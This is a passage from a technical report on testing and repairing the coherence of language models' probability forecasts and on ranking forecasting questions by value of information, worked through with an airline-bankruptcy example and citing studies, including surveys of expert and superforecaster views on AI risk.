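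When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs, the squared error fell by 76% for an event and its opposite, but by only 21% for complete lists of outcomes, where the typical gap fell from 47 points to 42. By the formula, noise made up about 85% of the squared error for an event and its opposite, and about 24% for the lists.

Potash separated the two by asking the same questions in three wordings. The table gives the gaps in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for a forecast near 50%. The last column gives the estimated gap that remains after removing variation between wordings.

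| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The persistent gap gives extra weight to large errors, so it can be higher than the average gap. DeepSeek, for example, was almost exact on most items but far off on a few. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly varied with the wording, while Gemini's contradictions tended to remain when the wording changed. The estimates are rough, and the 95% intervals for Opus, Grok and GLM include zero. The persistent errors varied in direction from item to item, so subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast would not remove them.

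Some systematic errors do have a common direction. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

On average, the models' sums were above zero when more terms were added than subtracted, and the excess grew with the imbalance. People's judgments show the same pattern. The models' answers to a repeated question also varied most when they were near 50%, as people's do. The larger models were more coherent, but no model was fully coherent.

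Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models, like people, pull each estimate towards a middle value. If the airline's probabilities all moved a fifth of the way towards 50%, the chance that it loses its credit line and goes bankrupt would rise from 7.5% to 16%, and the chance that it keeps the credit line and goes bankrupt would rise from 5.6% to 14.5%. These add up to 30.5%, but the direct estimate of bankruptcy would be only 20.5%. Zhu and Griffiths prefer this explanation, although one based on random noise fits their data about equally well.

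### Coherent and wrong

Forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be inaccurate. Zhu and Griffiths give the example of someone who thinks a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 40% chance of landing tails. A model that answered 50% to every question would also satisfy the law of total probability.

The shift towards 50% can also go almost unnoticed in a tree. It would raise P(C) from 30% to 34%, P(U|C) from 25% to 30%, and P(U|not C) from 8% to 16.4%. These imply a 21% chance of bankruptcy, which is only half a point from the direct estimate of 20.5%. Both are more than seven points too high. The product rule would reveal the problem, because the model's joint estimate is 16% when it should equal 34% × 30%, or 10.2%, so a system should test more than one rule.

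A contradiction is better evidence, because at least one of the estimates must be wrong. In Potash's test, answers with a large gap between the direct estimate and the one calculated from the parts had two to five times the error of answers with a small gap. This is partly arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. When the two conflicted badly, the direct estimate was usually further from the truth for Gemini, but the calculated one usually was for Haiku and DeepSeek.

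These tests lose their value if the model gives every number in one answer. It can generate 30%, 25% and 8%, combine them, and report 13.1% as its forecast of bankruptcy. The law of total probability then holds however poor the three original estimates were, and a reader can no longer see that the model would have given 10% if asked for the forecast separately.

Yuan and colleagues tried something similar, giving GPT-5.1 each set of related questions with its earlier forecasts and the rules those forecasts had to obey, and asking it to revise all the numbers together. The contradictions disappeared, but the Brier score was 4% worse than before. The prompt left out the evidence and reasoning behind the earlier forecasts, so the model had little basis for deciding which number to change. A system meant to both test for contradictions and produce a consistent tree should ask for each estimate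 separately and save those answers before showing the model the full set.

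## Repairing incoherent estimates

A forecaster who gives the airline a 10% chance of bankruptcy, when three other estimates imply 13.1%, has to change at least one of the four. *Coherentizing* a set of estimates means replacing them with nearby ones that are all consistent with a single joint distribution. Many coherent sets lie nearby, so the result depends on how the forecaster measures distance and which estimates seem most reliable.

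### The nearest coherent set

The airline and its credit line have four joint outcomes. Their probabilities are x₁ (bankrupt, line lost), x₂ (bankrupt, line kept), x₃ (not bankrupt, line lost) and x₄ (not bankrupt, line kept). Any four numbers that add up to 1, with none below zero, form a joint distribution. A least-squares repair looks for the one that minimizes

w₁(x₁ + x₂ − 0.10)² + w₂(x₁ + x₃ − 0.30)² + w₃(x₁/(x₁ + x₃) − 0.25)² + w₄(x₂/(x₂ + x₄) − 0.08)²

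Each bracket compares a probability implied by the joint distribution with the forecaster's estimate of it. The weights, w₁ to w₄, determine how heavily the repair penalizes changes to each estimate.

P(U) and P(C) are sums of the unknowns. If every estimate were such a sum, the total error would have no false low points, and standard software would reliably find the minimum. Conditional probabilities are ratios, so the error can have several low points, and a search may stop at one that isn't the lowest.

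A conditional causes difficulty only when the repair may adjust it, because one that must hold exactly can be written without a ratio, as x₁ = 0.25(x₁ + x₃). Minimizing the square of x₁ − 0.25(x₁ + x₃) avoids the ratio for an adjustable conditional, but it gives less weight to errors in unlikely branches. If the credit line had only a 2% chance of being lost, an error of 50 percentage points in P(U|C) would count as one point.

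### Three repairs of the airline's forecasts

| Repair | P(U) | P(C) | P(U\|C) | P(U\|not C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 10% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| Change only P(U) | 13.1% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| Shift both conditionals equally in log-odds | 10% | 30% | 19.5% | 5.9% |
| Least squares with equal weights | 11.9% | 29.7% | 24.4% | 6.6% |

Changing only P(U) suits a forecaster who guessed the 10%, while shifting the conditionals suits one who took it from a long record of airline failures. After the shift, the odds of bankruptcy are still 3.8 times as high if the airline loses its credit line, so in that sense the forecaster's view of how much the credit line matters is unchanged. The choice of repair also affects how valuable the crux appears, since the gap between the two conditionals is 17 points in one repair and 13.6 in the other.

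Least squares is not neutral, because how far it moves an estimate depends on how much the move closes the gap and not on how likely the estimate is to be wrong. It changes P(C) by only 0.3 points because changing P(C) does little to close the gap, whereas each point added to P(U) closes it by a full point.

The repair also depends on the unit used to measure changes. If P(U) and P(C) stay fixed and least squares adjusts the conditionals in percentage points, they become 23.4% and 4.3%, so the smaller one falls by almost half. For a risk as small as the superforecasters' 0.25% chance of extinction, least squares would barely penalize a cut to zero. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) discusses minimizing KL divergence instead. If the software calculates the divergence from the original estimate to the repaired one, cutting a nonzero probability to zero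 makes it infinite.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions*, point out that a "best" joint distribution is undefined until someone decides how much weight to give each conditional question. They fitted joint distributions to the predictions of TabPFN, a model that predicts from tabular data. Fitting its predictions of one variable from another did not always improve the fit in the opposite direction, and the results varied between datasets. A repair that closely matches a model's P(U|C) may therefore match its P(C|U) poorly, which matters if the tree also uses likelihood ratios.

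### Choosing which estimates to trust

Repeated runs can supply the weights. If a model's answers for P(U|C) vary widely while its answers for P(C) barely change, P(U|C) should get less weight. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and this method would assign that answer a high weight.

Tests with known answers can reveal such errors, which differed between models in the test by Potash. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the estimate calculated from the parts was closer to the truth in 64% of bad conflicts, which favours changing P(U). The results for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro favour correcting the parts, and DeepSeek's errors were mainly in the equivalent of P(C). Correcting only P(C) for the airline would lower the estimated chance of losing the credit line from 30% to 11.8%. These comparisons use only 16 to 32 conflicts per model, on invented problems, so a system would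 need its own test on real forecasts.

All these methods treat the contradiction as small errors spread over several estimates. If one number is a mistake, they spread the error to the others. In AMTAIR's version of the Carlsmith network, the misplaced 20.8% for disempowerment contradicted the 5% for catastrophe. Least squares would change the chance of disempowerment to about 13.5% and catastrophe to about 12.7%. Correcting the misplaced number instead gives Carlsmith's own estimates of 5.4% and 5%. A large gap between contradictory estimates is a reason to reread the model's reasoning before repairing anything.

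### Why some coherent set always scores better

A theorem about *proper* scores gives a reason to repair incoherent estimates even when nobody knows which one is wrong. A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, where lower is better, is proper. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance expects a score of 0.09 for saying 10% and 0.0904 for saying 12%. The distance between forecast and outcome is not a proper score, because the same person would expect 0.18 for saying 10% and 0.10 for saying 0%.

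Bruno de Finetti showed that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower squared error whatever happens. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves the same result for every continuous proper score that is summed over questions. It also proves that no other set is sure to beat a coherent one. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) replaces continuity with a weaker condition.

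The proof for squared error is geometric. Each way the events could turn out corresponds to a list of ones and zeros, and these lists are the corners of a solid. The coherent sets of forecasts are the weighted averages of the corners, so they fill the solid, and any incoherent set lies outside it. Moving an incoherent set to the nearest point of the solid brings it closer to every corner, including the one for the actual outcome. The score is the squared distance to that corner, and it falls by at least the square of the distance moved.

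For example, the forecaster gave 10% for bankruptcy, 7.5% for bankruptcy with the line lost, and 5.6% for bankruptcy with the line kept. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 13.1%. The nearest coherent set is about 11.0%, 6.5% and 4.6%. The table gives the total squared error on the three questions.

| What happens | Original estimates | Repaired estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Bankrupt, line lost | 1.66876 | 1.66844 |
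| Bankrupt, line kept | 1.70676 | 1.70644 |
| Not bankrupt | 0.01876 | 0.01844 |

The repaired estimates have a lower error in every case, but only by 0.0001 per question, a negligible amount. Some coherent sets can do worse than the original estimates. For example, raising P(U) to 13.1% and leaving the other two estimates unchanged would raise the total error to 0.02592 if the airline survives.

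Predd and colleagues state the theorem for plain events, and it does not automatically apply to conditional forecasts, which are not scored if their condition fails. The equal-weight repair of the airline's four estimates would score slightly worse than the original whenever the airline survives. Weighting each conditional's squared change by the probability of its condition restores the guarantee in this example. The repaired estimates are then 11.5%, 29.7%, 23.5% and 6.5%, and the total squared error falls by about 0.0005 in all four outcomes.

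### How much repair has helped people

The guaranteed gain from repair is larger for people whose estimates badly contradict each other. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked undergraduates to estimate the chances of simple and combined weather events. No student's estimates were coherent, but the researchers found coherent sets of probabilities close to them.

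Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, applied the idea to panels, looking for one coherent set of estimates as close as possible to everyone's. A simple average, by contrast, can be incoherent if the individual forecasts are incoherent, or if they are coherent but people answer different questions. Averaging a panel of models can also give incoherent estimates if some runs skip parts of a tree.

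In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues (2006) tested a faster version on five collections of forecasts. Each person had estimated ten simple events and 24 combinations, such as one stock beating the market and another not doing so. The table gives the average Brier scores.

| Subject | People | Original | Each person repaired | Panel averaged | Panel repaired together |
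|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| House prices and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing each person's answers separately cut the Brier score by 9% to 19%. Repairing the whole panel's answers together gave scores 3% to 14% lower than averaging them. Given the theorem, the improvement is no surprise, but it is much larger than in the airline example. The forecasters had a lot of room for improvement, since their original answers on stocks and house prices scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

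The researchers also measured the gap between the average forecast for events that happened and the average forecast for events that didn't, which the theorem does not cover. Repairing each person's answers separately widened this gap in all five collections. In four of the five, repairing the panel together did less well on this measure than repairing each person separately.

*Coherence weighting* gives less influence to people whose answers need more repair. One possible rule gives each person a weight of exp(−βd), where d is the distance between their original and repaired answers and β controls how steeply the weight falls as d grows. With β at 10, the airline forecaster would get about twice the weight of someone who put the chance of bankruptcy at 25% but gave the same three other estimates.

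*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* tested weights based on two measures of a person's likely credibility. It used nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on events related to the 2008 US presidential election. The weighted repair was significantly more accurate than the unweighted one and took about as long to run. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* extends the approach to single yes/no events by setting the weights from each person's answers to related questions.

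Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) offer two explanations for why giving more weight to coherent people's estimates can improve accuracy. In some tests, the correct answer follows from the rules of probability, so coherent people do well almost by definition. In others, coherence is a sign that someone knows the subject. They found support for both explanations, but weighting sometimes reduced accuracy, especially when it strongly favoured the most coherent people. Coherence may be a less reliable sign for language models, because a model that answers 50% to everything satisfies several of the rules.

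### ArbitrageForecaster

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* makes the most detailed attempt to repair language models' forecasts. Its betting measure finds the prices at which a trader makes the largest guaranteed profit from a model's contradictions. Those prices are coherent, so they can serve as repaired forecasts. For two wordings of the same question, the repaired forecast is the average of the two answers in log-odds. For the airline's four estimates, the method gives 11.5%, 29.5%, 22.2% and 6.9%, with a guaranteed profit of about a quarter of a cent. The calculation treats a bet as cancelled if its condition fails, so the profit is guaranteed even with conditional forecasts.

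ArbitrageForecaster applies the repair automatically. Given a question, it writes related questions, asks the model each one separately, repairs the answers together, and returns the repaired answer to the original question. It can also check several rules in turn, giving more weight to a forecast that already incorporates other answers so that the last rule does not dominate.

The repaired forecasts can still contradict each other, because each question is compared with its own set of related questions. Suppose a model answers 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it, and 70% to a rewording of that. The system compares the original with the first rewording and returns about 55% for the original. It then compares the first rewording with the second and returns about 65% for the first rewording. Repeating the repair on these forecasts reduces the gap, but the number of model calls grows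 very quickly. Using all ten rules would take 49 calls per question for one level of repair and 49⁴, or almost six million, for four levels. With GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model, the estimated cost per question rises from about 2 cents to about $2,500.

Paleka and colleagues therefore tested only three rules. The table shows their results for GPT-4o mini on news questions after four levels of repair (for the law of total probability, four successive repairs). Estimates count as a violation if they allow a guaranteed profit of at least one cent.

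| Rule used for repair | Violations of that rule | Violations of the product rule | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88% | 0.185 |
| An event and its opposite | 43% → 9% | 96% | 0.201 |
| Two wordings of one question | 27% → 3% | 95% | 0.175 |
| Law of total probability | 27% → 20% | 87% | 0.173 |

Each repair reduced violations of its own rule, but none greatly reduced violations of the product rule, which a tree's estimates must also satisfy. The repair that used an event and its opposite made the forecasts less accurate, possibly because GPT-4o mini forecasts negated questions poorly and the repair gives those answers as much weight as the original ones.

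The law of total probability looks more promising. A single repair lowered the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.172, and further repairs lowered it very little. But Paleka and colleagues report no reliable improvement in accuracy across their experiments, and this small gain may come just from combining several answers. They propose comparing the repair with a model that considers the same related events in its reasoning before it answers, which would show whether the formula itself helps.

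The joint revision that Yuan and colleagues tried with GPT-5.1 also reduced accuracy. Both experiments repaired estimates for small groups of related questions, not for a whole tree.

Another approach ignores the probabilities a model states. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) trained a second network to extract probabilities from the internal representations a model forms when it reads about events, while obeying rules such as the one for adding probabilities. The extracted probabilities were more coherent than the stated ones and close to the true values. The method requires access to a model's internals, so outside users could not apply it to models they can reach only through a company's service.

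### Repairing a large network piece by piece

The number of joint outcomes doubles with each yes/no event. The airline's two events have four outcomes, but the 23 events in the Carlsmith network have about 8.4 million. Finding the nearest coherent set of estimates is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Even checking whether a set is coherent can be this hard.

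Predd and colleagues made their 2006 method fast by repairing small groups of estimates one at a time. One group might contain two events and the combination "both happen". Repairing one group can make another that shares an event with it incoherent, so the software goes through all the groups repeatedly until the numbers settle. This took no more than ten rounds in any of the five collections. For the stock forecasts, the method took about ten seconds on a computer of the time, while the earlier method took hours. It lost almost no accuracy. The average Brier score was 0.273 for individual repairs, compared with 0.272 for the exact solution. No step can worsen the total Brier score, so the software can safely stop early.

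Estimates can be coherent within every group and still be incoherent overall. Suppose three rivals each have a 50% chance of buying the airline, and at most one can succeed. Any two of these forecasts are coherent because they add up to 100%, but all three add up to 150%, which is impossible. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about testing a model's beliefs in pairs.

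A strict tree avoids this problem if each group contains an event and all its parents. Neighbouring groups then share only one event and never form a loop, so they fit together into one joint distribution if each group is coherent and shared events have the same probability in each. In a network where expensive fuel affects both the bank and the airline's routes, the groups can form a loop, and the software then needs larger groups that cover it.

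A simpler option is to keep only the probability tables and calculate everything else from them. Any complete set of tables in a Bayesian network defines a joint distribution, so contradictions arise only when the model also estimates something the tables already imply, such as the overall chance of bankruptcy. Discarding that extra estimate is the same as changing only P(U). This requires no extra computation, but it assumes every table is correct and discards an estimate that may have been better than the calculated one.

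## Ranking questions by value of information

Once a tree has coherent probabilities, a forecaster can calculate how much each crux's answer should reveal about the ultimate question, then rank the cruxes by that amount to help decide which to follow and which to drop. The calculation is simple, but small errors in the forecasts can change the ranking.

### From entropy to value of information

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a forecast is. For an event with probability p, the entropy in bits is

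H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. With the coherent forecast of 13.1%, the airline's bankruptcy has an entropy of 0.560 bits. KL divergence measures how far a new forecast p is from an old forecast q:

KL(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q))

A crux's value of information (VOI) is the divergence its answer is expected to produce:

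VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C) ‖ P(U))

For the lost credit line, this is 0.3 × 0.074 + 0.7 × 0.019, or 0.035 bits. McCaslin and colleagues interpret VOI as the expected improvement in a forecaster's log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

A forecaster who is already almost certain has little to learn. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of U at one in a million. To be coherent, this person can assign at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to learning something that raises the forecast to 0.1%. The *percent of maximum VOI* (POM VOI) accounts for this by dividing VOI by H(P(U)). For the credit line, POM VOI is 0.035 / 0.560, or 6.3%.

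When the forecasts are coherent, VOI also equals the expected fall in entropy:

VOI = H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U|C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))

In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues treat the two as equal for a single answer, but the two are equal only on average over both answers. Learning that the airline has lost its credit line is informative, but it moves the forecast closer to 50% and raises its entropy from 0.560 to 0.811 bits.

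### Unlikely but dramatic cruxes

Suppose a second crux is whether regulators will ground the airline's whole fleet. A grounding has only a 1% chance of happening but would raise the chance of bankruptcy to 60%.

| Crux | P(C) | P(U\|C) | Likelihood ratio | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline loses its credit line | 30% | 25% | 2.2 | 6.3% |
| Regulators ground the fleet | 1% | 60% | 10 | 1.6% |
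| The same, if bankruptcy were then certain | 1% | 100% | Infinite | 5.3% |

The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence would be if the event happened, but not how likely the event is. Ranking by likelihood ratio would put the grounding first, even though it almost certainly won't happen and learning that it didn't would lower the chance of bankruptcy by only half a percentage point.

An unlikely crux can still score well if much of the total risk comes from cases where it occurs. That share is P(C) × P(U|C) / P(U), which is 57% for the credit line and 5% for the grounding. The share was 50% for the superforecaster whose score for administrative disempowerment was 25%.

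VOI also gives large changes more weight than a simple average does. Two of the credit thresholds considered earlier, "below $400 million" and "zero", changed the bankruptcy forecast by an average of 1.5 points, but their POM VOI scores are 0.6% and 2.1%. The second score is higher because "zero" could raise the forecast to 50%.

### How contradictions distort the score

The KL and entropy formulas give different results when the forecasts are incoherent. Let q be the stated P(U), which was originally 10% for the airline, and let m be the value implied by the other forecasts, 13.1%. The ratio P(U|C) / q in the KL formula equals P(U|C) / m multiplied by m / q. Taking logarithms and averaging over both answers gives

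KL formula = coherent VOI using m + KL(m ‖ q)

For the airline, the KL formula gives 0.042 bits, which is the 0.035 bits it would give if P(U) were changed to m, plus an extra 0.007. This extra term is never negative, so a mismatch between P(U) and m can only raise the KL value. The entropy formula gives −0.056 bits, because the forecaster starts with 0.469 bits of uncertainty and expects to have 0.525 bits after learning the answer. Coherent forecasts can't give a negative result, so a system that calculates both values can treat any difference between them as a warning that the forecasts are incoherent.

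Repairing the forecasts removes the warning, but the score then depends on the repair.

| Forecasts used | VOI in bits | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|
| Original, KL formula | 0.042 | 9.0% |
| Original, entropy formula | −0.056 | −11.9% |
| Change only P(U) | 0.035 | 6.3% |
| Shift both conditionals equally in log-odds | 0.028 | 6.0% |
| Least squares with equal weights | 0.041 | 7.8% |
| Change only P(C) | 0.019 | 4.0% |
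| Change only P(U\|not C) | 0.070 | 14.9% |

The last row matters because McCaslin and colleagues asked only for P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), which determine P(U|not C). If they had asked the airline forecaster for only those three, the crux would have scored 14.9%, and nobody would have known that the forecaster's own figure for P(U|not C) was 8%.

Hickman and Agrawal defend leaving the inconsistency in the score in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* (cited earlier under the name Molly), where they treat such a conflict as a sign that the crux matters. Their code therefore accepts all four forecasts without checking that they agree. It also labels its results as bits but uses base-10 logarithms, so it would give 0.013 for the airline instead of 0.042.

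Their argument is a good reason to ask about a crux, but a weaker reason to wait for its answer. The forecaster gains the insight worth 0.007 bits on noticing the contradiction, whatever happens to the credit line. Suppose the forecaster first gave a 10% chance of bankruptcy, then gave 13.1% whether or not some other event happened. Learning whether that event happened would be useless, but the KL formula would still give the question 1.5% of the maximum. A language model may answer each question in a separate call, so the difference between its forecasts might also be noise. A system could report the two parts separately, using KL(m ‖ q) to decide which forecasts to review and the coherent VOI to rank the cruxes.

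### Measuring what would settle a disagreement

A crux can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. *Value of discrimination* (VOD) measures how much of their disagreement its answer is expected to remove. If their forecasts are a and b, their disagreement is

D = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a)

The first term is what the second person would gain by adopting the first person's forecast if that forecast were right, and the other term is the reverse. VOD is the current disagreement minus the expected disagreement after the answer:

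VOD = D(now) − [w × D(if C) + (1 − w) × D(if not C)]

Here w is a compromise between the two people's estimates of P(C), found by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Dividing VOD by D(now) gives the share of the disagreement that the crux is expected to remove.

For example, a bank analyst might hold the coherent airline forecasts while the airline's manager is more optimistic.

| Forecast | Analyst | Manager | Disagreement |
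|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 13.1% | 5% | 0.123 bits |
| Loss of the credit line | 30% | 10% | – |
| Bankruptcy if the line is lost | 25% | 23% | 0.003 bits |
| Bankruptcy if the line is kept | 8% | 3% | 0.075 bits |

The compromise estimate of P(C) is 18%, which makes the expected disagreement 0.062 bits, so resolving the crux should remove about half of the disagreement. Losing the line would almost end it, because the two people nearly agree about what would happen next. But keeping the line is much more likely and accounts for about two-thirds of the expected gain.

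VOD can be negative if people expect the answer to drive them further apart. McCaslin and colleagues used quick VOD estimates to choose two questions for their main survey, one on administrative disempowerment and one on the absence of aligned AGI by 2070. In that survey, a "yes" to the second question would have widened the gap between experts and superforecasters, because the experts raised their estimates given a "yes" and the superforecasters lowered theirs. The question's overall VOD also depends on how far a "no" would bring the groups together.

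*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) applies VOD to the institute's adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. By the formula above, the estimates differ by 1.53 bits. This disagreement would fall by about 14% if the sceptics doubled their estimate to 0.24%, but by less than 1% if the worried group lowered its estimate by the same 0.12 percentage points. A small change in the sceptics' estimate can therefore produce a high VOD while barely changing the gap in percentage points.

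### Noise at low probabilities

The same sensitivity affects VOI. Suppose a model puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% and gives a crux a 10% chance. Raising P(U|C) from 0.2% to 0.4% would increase the crux's score from 0.6% to 3.9% of the maximum. Raising the airline's P(U|C) by 0.2 percentage points would increase its score only from 6.3% to 6.5%.

Contradictions also distort the score more at low probabilities. If a forecaster states P(U) as 0.25% but the conditional forecasts imply 0.5%, the KL formula adds 5.5% of the maximum to the score. For comparison, the superforecasters' best question in the study of AI risk scored 6.34% in total.

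Noise can also make an irrelevant crux look informative, because VOI counts movement in either direction. Suppose a crux has a 50% chance of occurring and no bearing on a risk with a probability of 0.1%. If one run gives a P(U|C) of 0.15% and the next gives 0.05%, each run yields a score of 1.7%, about the same as the superforecasters' third-ranked question. Averaging the two scores still gives 1.7%, whereas averaging the forecasts first gives the correct score of zero. With dozens of cruxes to rank, some will reach the top because of such errors.

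Averaging first is less suitable when the forecasts come from different people, because it can hide real disagreement and produce impossible figures. For administrative disempowerment, the superforecasters' average P(C) was 16%, and a "yes" multiplied their estimates of extinction risk by 13.4 on average. Multiplying these averages implies that the event is involved in more than 200% of the risk. McCaslin and colleagues instead calculated a score for each person and averaged the scores.

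They also tested the rankings by repeatedly resampling the answers and counting how often each question beat others from the same period. Among the superforecasters, the question about a million deaths had the highest average score but won only 67% of its comparisons. The question about shutting down a power-seeking system, with an average score of 1.59%, won 87%. A ranking of a model's cruxes could report such win rates across repeated runs, though they would not reveal an error the model makes every time.

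### Choosing several cruxes

The two highest-scoring cruxes may not be the most informative pair. The airline's downgrade tends to accompany the loss of its credit line, so a forecaster who knows about the credit line already knows much of what the downgrade would reveal. To score a set of cruxes, a forecaster calculates the divergence for every combination of answers and weights each divergence by the probability of that combination.

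Suppose there is also a 20% chance of a pilots' strike, unrelated to the credit line. If the airline loses the line, the chance of bankruptcy is 45% with a strike and 20% without one. If it keeps the line, the chances are 16% and 6%.

| Answers learned | POM VOI |
|---|---|
| Credit line | 6.3% |
| Downgrade | 4.4% |
| Strike | 3.3% |
| Credit line and downgrade | 7.2% |
| Credit line and strike | 9.8% |

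The strike has the lowest score by itself, but it adds far more than the downgrade once the forecaster knows about the credit line.

Checking every set quickly becomes impractical, since 30 cruxes contain 142,506 groups of five. A *greedy* method picks the best single crux, then repeatedly adds the one that improves the set most. It would choose correctly here but can miss cruxes that matter only in combination. For example, an airline that fixes its fuel price in advance may suffer if the market price falls, because its rivals' costs drop, while an airline that doesn't may suffer if the price rises. Suppose each event has an independent 50% chance, and the risk of bankruptcy is 23.2% in the two bad combinations and 3% in the other two. Learning either answer alone leaves the forecast at 13.1%, so each crux scores zero, but together they score 12.9%.

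McCaslin and colleagues chose four questions, mainly by their individual scores, and asked seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers. The group's average estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting value if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 times that value if none did. Forecasts like these are enough to calculate the value of any pair of these questions.

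The experts McCaslin and colleagues interviewed often combined several conditions in a single question. Of the 25 questions on alignment, ten joined different themes, eight with "and" and two with "or". The researchers suspect that most of the very best questions combine conditions, because adding independent information can usually make a good question slightly better. In the airline example, whether combining conditions helps depends on the connecting word. "Will it lose its credit line or face a strike?" scores 7.4%, but the version with "and" scores 5.2%, less than the credit line alone. Learning the two answers separately scores higher than either version, at 9.8%.

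### Models choosing questions in closed tasks

Researchers have tested information-based selection mainly on tasks in which a model asks questions to identify a hidden answer, such as a disease or an object in a game of 20 Questions. These tests take minutes, and the correct answer is known.

In *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a model proposes several questions and sorts the remaining possibilities by whether each would produce a "yes" or a "no". The model then generates follow-up questions for each answer, and software chooses the opening question with the highest expected reward over several steps. Looking ahead could find pairs of questions, like those about the fuel price and the airline's contract, that a greedy method misses. Across the game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis and troubleshooting, the method raised success rates by an average of 38.1% over simply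 prompting the model.

Their formula for information gain can't be used unchanged for question trees. In their tasks, each possibility determines the answer, and they treat all possibilities as equally likely. The information gained then equals the entropy of the answer, so the best question divides the possibilities in half. In a question tree, the answer to a crux is only loosely related to U. Their formula would give the credit line 0.88 bits, which is 25 times its actual value and more than the total uncertainty about bankruptcy.

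Estimating that relationship requires reliable probabilities. Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, found that uncertainty estimated from a model's answer probabilities barely changed during games of 20 Questions, although it should have fallen with each clue. The model chose worse questions as a result.

One method replaces entropy with the size of a *prediction set*, a list of answers that remain plausible. It uses examples with known answers to set a probability threshold so that the list contains the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A longer list means more uncertainty. The method was more accurate and needed fewer questions than earlier information-based methods. But if the ultimate question is yes/no, the list can have at most two answers, which is too coarse to distinguish a 13% risk from an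 8% one. A distant question also has few comparable examples for setting the threshold.

Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Language Model*, include the cost of obtaining information. Their method, CuriosiTree, chooses the action with the highest value of

expected information gain − λ × cost

where λ determines how much the cost matters. In a simulated clinic, a model acting as the doctor could reason further or search Wikipedia at a cost of 1, question the patient at a cost of 2, or order a laboratory test at a cost of 3. To estimate an action's value, the model had to simulate its possible results, but these varied too little. Cooper and colleagues corrected this by making it simulate a result for each of the leading diagnoses.

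In 50 trials with a simulated lupus patient, CuriosiTree succeeded more often and at lower cost than a model that rated the actions itself. This is some reason to calculate a crux's value from its probabilities instead of asking a model how informative the crux seems. The evidence is limited because another model played the patient and the main results cover one disease. CuriosiTree also approximated information gain by counting how many candidate diagnoses a result would rule out.

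The experiment also shows that entropy can fall without any learning. In 62% of the 95 reasoning steps that Cooper and colleagues examined, the entropy of the model's distribution fell even though the model had received no new evidence. The leading diagnosis stayed the same in 84% of the steps.

Miscalibration can be harder to notice in a question tree. If a model moved all the airline's probabilities a fifth of the way towards 50%, they would still nearly satisfy the law of total probability, but the credit line's POM VOI would fall from 6.3% to 2.3%. The size of the fall depends on each crux's probabilities, so the ranking of the cruxes might change too. One external check is whether market prices move when the answers arrive.

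### Information that changes a decision

VOI does not depend on what anyone will do with the answer. *Decision value* is the expected benefit of choosing an action after learning the answer rather than before. Suppose a fuel supplier must decide whether to sell to the airline on credit. The sale earns $10,000 if the airline survives and loses $60,000 if it goes bankrupt.

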